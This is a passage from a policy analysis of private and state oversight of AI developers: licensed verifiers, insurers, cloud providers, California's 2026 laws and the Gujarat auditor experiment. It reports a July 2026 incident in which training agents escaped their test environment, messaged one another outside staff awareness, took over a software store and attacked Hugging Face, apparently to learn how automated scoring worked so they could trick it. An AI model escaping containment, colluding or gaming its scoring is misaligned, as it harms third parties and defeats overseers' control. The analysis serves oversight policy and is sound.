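Supporters of IVOs reply that the government would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that passed developers too easily. Ball says his design includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and he wants several verifiers partly so that different approaches can compete. Weil answers that a government able to second-guess the verifiers' technical judgments would have much less need for verifiers.

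Weil's answer goes too far, because checking a sample of someone's work takes far fewer people than doing all of it. A state with ten experts couldn't evaluate every model at every laboratory, but it might repeat one important test from each verifier every year. The *p* in the formula depends on how often a verifier expects such a check. But Weil is right that the state needs some experts of its own, because an agency that only reads the verifiers' paperwork will rarely notice when one passes a model it should have failed.

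### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from factories in western India. In Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. [Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*], ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system. At the others, the researchers changed how auditors got their work and pay:

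- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool of money.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate emissions, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new arrangements cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their skill or character.

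Average pollution from the plants also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator tended to save its harshest punishments, such as closure, for extreme violations. Honest auditing therefore reduced pollution with the help of a regulator that could act on the results.

The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because the treated plants received all of them at once. The formula above suggests that assigning verifiers would matter a great deal. If a customer can't switch verifiers, the verifier loses nothing by failing that customer, so even a small chance of being caught makes honest reporting more profitable. California's laws adopt little of the Gujarat package.

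| Change in Gujarat | California's enacted laws |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer chooses |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | The developer can pay at market rates, but an IVO's fee can't depend on the result |
| Random repeat measurements | No such duty; the agency may investigate reports of misconduct by registered auditors |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None |

The ban on fees that depend on the result is worthwhile but incomplete. It prevents a bonus for a favourable finding, but a verifier still knows that it could lose next year's contract after an unfavourable one.

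Repeat measurements would be the hardest part of Gujarat's system for a state to copy for AI. An engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney a week later and compare it with a legal limit. A second team testing an AI model would need the same version of the model, the same tools and enough computing power, and might have no agreed limit to compare the result with. Containment checks would be easier to repeat, because a second team could try to break out of the same test environment. The state could also test verifiers by hiding a flaw in a model and seeing whether they find it.

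Random assignment also has drawbacks. A new verifier would need months to understand a laboratory, and each new team with access to its secrets would increase the risk of a leak. Three-year assignments, during which the developer could not dismiss the verifier, would reduce both problems and keep much of the benefit.

Governments have struggled to adopt assignment even after a disaster. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan for a board to assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission after a study, and the commission never introduced the plan. A similar plan for AI would affect developers that include some of the richest companies in the world.

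### California's November recommendations

Newsom's executive order asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on stronger rules, including whether verifiers should work inside the laboratories. The Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts, including Hadfield. Its recommendations are much closer to her model than the laws Newsom had signed two months earlier were.

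*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a system in which the state would set baseline safety standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state receive verifiers' findings without redactions, and it raises the possibility that the state, not the developer, would assign the verifier. Those two changes would address the biggest gaps in the enacted laws, because the state can do little with an honest finding that only the developer reads.

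Companies would also need a verified plan for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A verifier could test the plan by running a drill and timing how long the last copy of a model took to stop. Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Verifiers would find a cap harder to check, because people and AI systems often share research work and it is unclear when the people have stopped contributing.

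These are only recommendations. The legislature would have to pass laws to make verification compulsory or create the shutdown power, and no such bill appears to have followed by early December. The governor's summary says the baseline standards should apply to all AI companies. If compulsory verification also applied to all of them, thousands of small firms would compete with the frontier laboratories for the same few experts.

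### Too few evaluators and too little access

In an opinion article, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. She also writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is far higher than at universities. A private verification company could recruit some of those graduates, but would have to compete with the laboratories for them.

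Compulsory verification may be easier to pay for than to staff. If a verifier needed 40 specialists at $1 million each, they would cost $40 million, or about five hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The verifier would also have to find 40 people who understand the newest models and have no ties to the developer. AB 1405's 12-month rule excludes some people who have just left the relevant jobs and may know best where the problems are. The rule is still sensible, because someone who recently designed a safeguard is a poor judge of it. Verifiers could interview such people as witnesses without letting them write the findings.

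California's laws may also steer the work towards accountants. Licensed accountants and their firms can satisfy AB 1405's independence and reporting rules largely by following their own profession's standards. They have long experience of checking whether a company follows its procedures, but most have never tested whether an AI agent can escape. The law requires an audit team to have that expertise, so an accounting firm would need to hire or borrow it. Much will depend on how willing the agency is to enforce this requirement.

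A shortage of verifiers also makes it harder to punish a bad one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its work for the energy company Enron, leaving four large firms to audit most big American companies. In 2005, prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution of one of the four, KPMG, for selling illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another firm. If only two organizations can evaluate a frontier model, a state that revokes the licence of one will leave the other with a monopoly, and possibly with more work than it can do.

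Access to the developer's systems is as important as expertise. Hatheway notes that outside audits need data and computing that private companies largely control. In a 2025 experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would. Four teams are too few for a precise estimate, and real flaws may be harder to find than a planted one.

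OpenAI's independent investigators had limited access after the July attack. Under AB 1405, an auditor with as little access would have to record the material gaps, but the report would go to the developer that had limited the access. A state that wanted better evidence could set a minimum level of access by law and treat a refusal to grant it as a failed audit. It could also require verifiers to work on the developer's premises, so that sensitive files never had to leave the building.

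## Whether outside parties make up for weak penalties

A verifier with full access to a laboratory might find a dangerous fault and have no power to make the developer fix it. A cloud provider has that power but might never hear about the fault. To judge whether such parties can make up for small state fines, it helps to ask three questions about each of them:

1. Detection: can it find out about a breach?
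2. Stake: does it lose money if it stays silent?
3. Cost: can it make the breach cost the developer more than the developer gains?

The answers depend on how much harm the breach could do. A chatbot that misquotes refund rules causes frequent small losses. The richest developers could pay for an accident such as a cyberattack that causes $5 billion in damage, but nobody could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The table gives a judgment for each case, assuming the laws and contracts of December 2026.

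| Party and question | Frequent small losses | Large but payable accident | Catastrophe beyond anyone's means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer: detection | Yes, from claims | In part, through inspections | Hardly, as it has no past cases to study |
| Insurer: stake | Yes, if its policies cover AI | Yes, up to the policy limit | A tiny share of the loss |
| Insurer: cost | Sometimes, through prices and deductibles | Seldom, as the developer can go without cover | No |
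| Cloud provider: detection | No | Only the size of a training run | Only the size of a training run |
| Cloud provider: stake | No | Little, and acting could lose it a customer | Some, but acting still costs it money first |
| Cloud provider: cost | Yes, but a cut-off would be far too severe | Yes, if the developer rents its computing | Yes, if the provider acts in time |
| Verifier: detection | Yes, by testing samples | Yes for containment and security, with enough access | In part, as no known test predicts a catastrophe |
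| Verifier: stake | No, and speaking up may lose it a fee | Only if the state catches lenient verifiers | Only if the state catches lenient verifiers |
| Verifier: cost | If customers demand its approval | If a law or contract depends on its approval | If a law lets it block training or release |

A standards body fails on all three questions, though it helps other parties detect breaches by defining what a breach is.

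Insurers come closest to making up for weak penalties, but only for frequent small losses. Developers already have the most reason to prevent these losses, because their customers notice them.

Cloud providers can easily impose a loss larger than what a developer gains by skipping a test. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $184 million in sales from one day without any service. Even a 1 per cent chance of that loss would outweigh the $1.3 million that the developer in the earlier example gained. But few developers would believe that a provider would cut off thousands of businesses over one skipped test, so the threat has little effect.

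Parties with different strengths could work together if they shared what they knew. For example, a verifier could tell an insurer about a fault, and the insurer could refuse to renew the developer's policy until the developer fixed it. This helps much less with catastrophes, because three parties that could each lose a few hundred million dollars would together bear only roughly 0.1% of a trillion-dollar loss.

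### What happened in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case for testing these judgments. Most of the known facts come from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour by AI models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through a flaw in a software store they share. Around this time, a team at OpenAI sees agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. |
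| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in a hacking test and decide that the test need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | The software store fails, and staff find that agents have taken control of it. OpenAI takes it offline, restricts access and resumes hacking tests two days later. |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out through another flaw and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
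| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents' part in the attack, and it stops the tests. |

According to METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that a mistake had made impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could trick it.

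Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It could remove the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI had several chances to do so before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

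OpenAI investigated with help from its lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. Even unpaid investigators may have reason to stay on good terms with developers. METR disclosed that it didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

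The attack cost OpenAI fairly little in direct expenses. Estimates in Forlini (2026), *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the computing used in its investigation at $4 million to $15 million, some of which may have come out of the existing research budget. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for $100 million of computing to support cyber defence, but OpenAI had not publicly agreed when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared. He chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI*.

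Changing its practices cost OpenAI more. It paused some training for two weeks and added safeguards that increase the computing needed for parts of its training by about 20 per cent, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to this attack alone. The 20 per cent figure is a rare hint of how much a developer saves by going without such safeguards. If the affected training cost $1 billion a year without them, the saving would be $200 million, far more than a $1 million fine or a $3 million insurance discount.

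Fifteen states demanded more transparency from OpenAI in August, and California sued in November. The penalties California seeks apply to each defendant separately, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). With two named defendants, the earlier figure of $200,000 for the 80 reported losses of control would double to $400,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate of the investigation's computing costs.

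### What outside parties might have changed

Nobody can know how outside parties would have affected the attack, but a standard that said when a test must stop might have helped most. OpenAI had plenty of warnings before July, but its staff could decide to carry on. The company has since adopted such a rule. Its monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June staff confirmed that the activity was real, so the same rule would probably have stopped that test. Someone would still have needed to enforce the standard, because a deadline can tempt staff to call an alert false.

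A verifier could have found the agents' messages, which had been accumulating since May. An annual audit might easily have missed them, but a verifier working in the laboratory and sampling the logs would have had about two months to notice them. OpenAI says that even after the software store failed, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the messages' significance. An outsider might have asked about them before the tests resumed. Reading the logs would still have been hard. METR had more than 1,000 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable".

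An insurer could have required OpenAI to report any serious loss of control at once and to get an independent check before resuming. The failure on 5 July would have triggered both conditions. OpenAI resumed after two days, so the insurer would have needed to put these conditions in the policy beforehand and have an expert on call. The insurer could also have required automated monitoring during tests. OpenAI later found that the review system it uses for its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

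But an insurer might not have had enough at stake to insist on any of this. Without a lawsuit from Hugging Face, a liability insurer would have had no large claim to pay. An insurer that expects victims not to sue its customer has less reason to prevent accidents.

A cloud provider probably wouldn't have noticed the attack. Hugging Face's records of it contained about 17,000 events over several days, which would hardly stand out in a large laboratory's traffic. But a provider could have blocked the test environment's connections with controls outside the environment, which the agents inside couldn't change. It could also have shut the agents down quickly if OpenAI had asked, but OpenAI didn't know it needed to ask until 20 July.

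### When one control weakens another

Insurers and verifiers depend on the state because liability law gives developers a reason to buy insurance and audits. Where nobody sues, insurance and a good audit are worth little to a developer. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers can't price AI risks until the law makes clear who must pay for harm. Freedman isn't a neutral judge of private oversight, since he runs Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, but the July attack supports their point.

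Private controls can also undo the state's work. If an insurer pays a share *s* of the sanction, the earlier deterrence condition becomes

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *S* > *G*

A policy that covered 90 per cent of the fine would cut the expected penalty in the earlier example from $100,000 to $10,000. The insurer could restore the incentive to comply by charging lawbreakers more, but it would have to identify them, which the state also struggles to do.

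Section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code bars insurance policies from paying a fine, penalty or restitution when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws Bonta is using against OpenAI. It also bars insurers from paying to defend such claims. The section doesn't mention penalties under SB 53, so it is less clear whether a developer could insure against those. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority bans the firms it regulates from insuring against its fines. Lawmakers who write a new AI penalty could easily add a similar ban.

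A certificate that blocks lawsuits can weaken insurance as well as liability. If victims can't sue a certified developer, it doesn't need insurance against their claims. A state that used this protection to encourage certification would therefore remove insurers' reason to inspect the developer. An Ohio bill would be milder. According to Hadfield and Freedman, it would give developers that submit to a licensed verifier a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, like the one California dropped from SB 813.

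Even a presumption weakens a developer's incentive to be careful. The developer in the earlier example expected lawsuits over misuse to cost it $100 million a year. If the presumption halved victims' chances of winning, that expected cost would fall by $50 million a year. Verification would have to improve the developer's conduct enough to make up for the weaker incentive.

### When companies really police themselves

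Jodi Short and Michael Toffel have studied how public pressure affects companies' promises, using evidence from American industrial plants and the Audit Policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which rewards companies for reporting their own violations. If a company finds a violation through regular audits and reports it within 21 days, the EPA waives the punitive part of the fine. If the company found the violation some other way, the EPA waives 75 per cent of that part. In both cases, the EPA can still make the company give up what it gained from the violation.

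Inspections affect whether this offer is worth taking. Suppose a plant saved $200,000 by breaking a rule and faces a further $1 million fine. If it confesses under the full waiver, it pays $200,000. If it stays silent and inspectors catch it, it pays $1.2 million. Silence is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below one in six.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Toffel compiled a comprehensive data set on the policy and found that plants were more likely to report themselves after recent inspections or other enforcement, as the example would predict. However, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported under the policy tended to be minor, such as missing paperwork.

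Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that committed to police themselves actually improved. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters.

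A third study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), found that plants that did report themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators moved inspections and enforcement to other plants. On average, then, regulators were right to trust the self-reporting plants. But an earlier version of the study found strong evidence of improvement only at plants that already had clean records.

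If AI developers behave like these plants, California has created poor conditions for self-regulation. Under SB 53, developers publish commitments, but nobody regularly inspects the companies. Conditions are even worse for a developer that promises reforms only after a serious failure, while several states are investigating it. Insurers and verifiers might observe developers closely without threatening punishment. But Short and Toffel studied government regulators, so it's uncertain whether private inspectors would have the same effect.

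### What gets lost between the parties

The July attack shows how slowly information can travel even between two companies that want to cooperate. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its part in the attack three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Until then, Hugging Face had records of the attack and OpenAI had records of its agents, but neither knew that the two were connected.

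Insurers and verifiers would have known less than either company. SB 53's incident reports go to the state, and an auditor's report under California's new law goes to the developer. Insurers have no record of a near miss that leads to no claim. CSIS judges that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable, and that the most basic failure is insurers' lack of information.

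CSIS recommends an incident database at NIST, modelled on the confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes. That system works partly because NASA runs it rather than the agency that punishes pilots, and because reporting in time usually protects a pilot from a penalty for an unintentional violation. An AI version could give insurers data on near misses, which they never see. But the protection would need limits, or a developer could escape punishment for recklessness by reporting it quickly.

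A database would record what happened but not necessarily why. METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so an insurer deciding whether to suspend cover would have to act on preliminary findings.

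Even when several parties know about a breach, competition law restricts what they can do together. If the largest cloud companies agreed to refuse to serve any developer that failed an audit, the developer could accuse them of an illegal boycott, and a good purpose might not be a defense. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the US Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copied designs, even though the designers said they were fighting piracy.

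American insurers are partly exempt from federal competition law because the states regulate them, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts. *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993) concerned claims that insurers and reinsurers had pressed the Insurance Services Office, which also wrote the AI exclusions, to narrow its standard liability policy. The Supreme Court allowed some of the boycott claims to proceed. Each company can generally refuse a developer on its own, but the developer can go to a competitor. A law requiring all of them to refuse would avoid most of the legal risk, because the companies would be obeying the state instead of an agreement among themselves.

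Several overseers can also be less careful than one if each assumes that another has checked. If an insurer, a cloud provider and a state agency each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a faulty test environment, and they check independently, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5 per cent. If all three instead rely on a certificate from the same verifier, who also has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the fault, the chance of catching it falls to 50 per cent.

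At OpenAI, one team saw unauthorised internet access in May and other staff handled an alert in June, but nobody stopped the agents. Separate organizations have less contact with each other, so they could make the same mistake more easily. A contract or law could reduce the risk by naming who must check each safeguard and who must act on a bad result.

### Whether private oversight delays law or prepares for it

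Critics fear that private oversight makes lawmakers think the problem is under control. Hadfield and Freedman accept that voluntary self-regulation can weaken support for binding rules by giving "the appearance of accountability without its substance". Survey experiments support this. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that modest voluntary environmental measures by companies reduced support for compulsory ones. Surveys can't show what legislatures go on to do, but the study suggests that a company can gain politically by promising less than a law would demand.

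The history of computer security, which CSIS cites in defence of insurers, is more ambiguous. From the mid-1990s into the 2020s, Congress passed laws only for particular sectors, and insurers' requirements may have made a general law seem less urgent. But Congress also leaves many problems unsolved where insurers play no part, so this is weak evidence that insurers delayed a general law.

Railways offer a better example of private rules that prepared the way for public ones. American railway workers used to stand between wagons to connect them, and many lost fingers or were crushed. In the late 1880s an association of railway engineers adopted a safer automatic coupler as its standard, but many companies didn't want to pay for it. The standard helped show that the change was practical, and in 1893 Congress made automatic couplers compulsory, which forced companies that had ignored the standard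 to use them.

SB 53 is meant to prepare for later laws in a different way, by making developers produce evidence that can inform them. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and other researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law takes this approach because lawmakers may choose bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The report also concludes that the government needs enough information about serious incidents. It may not be getting that information if even the July attack fell below the reporting threshold.

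California continued to consider stricter rules after adopting voluntary verification. Governor Newsom's administration recommended compulsory checks only two months after he signed the voluntary scheme into law. Public demand for regulation has also persisted. Hadfield and Freedman report that nearly 70 per cent of American adults in a recent Quinnipiac survey said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Voluntary verification deserves little credit for the November recommendations, because no verifier had yet been designated under the new law. The attack on Hugging Face had probably done more to persuade officials, who learned of it because the victim and OpenAI chose to disclose it.
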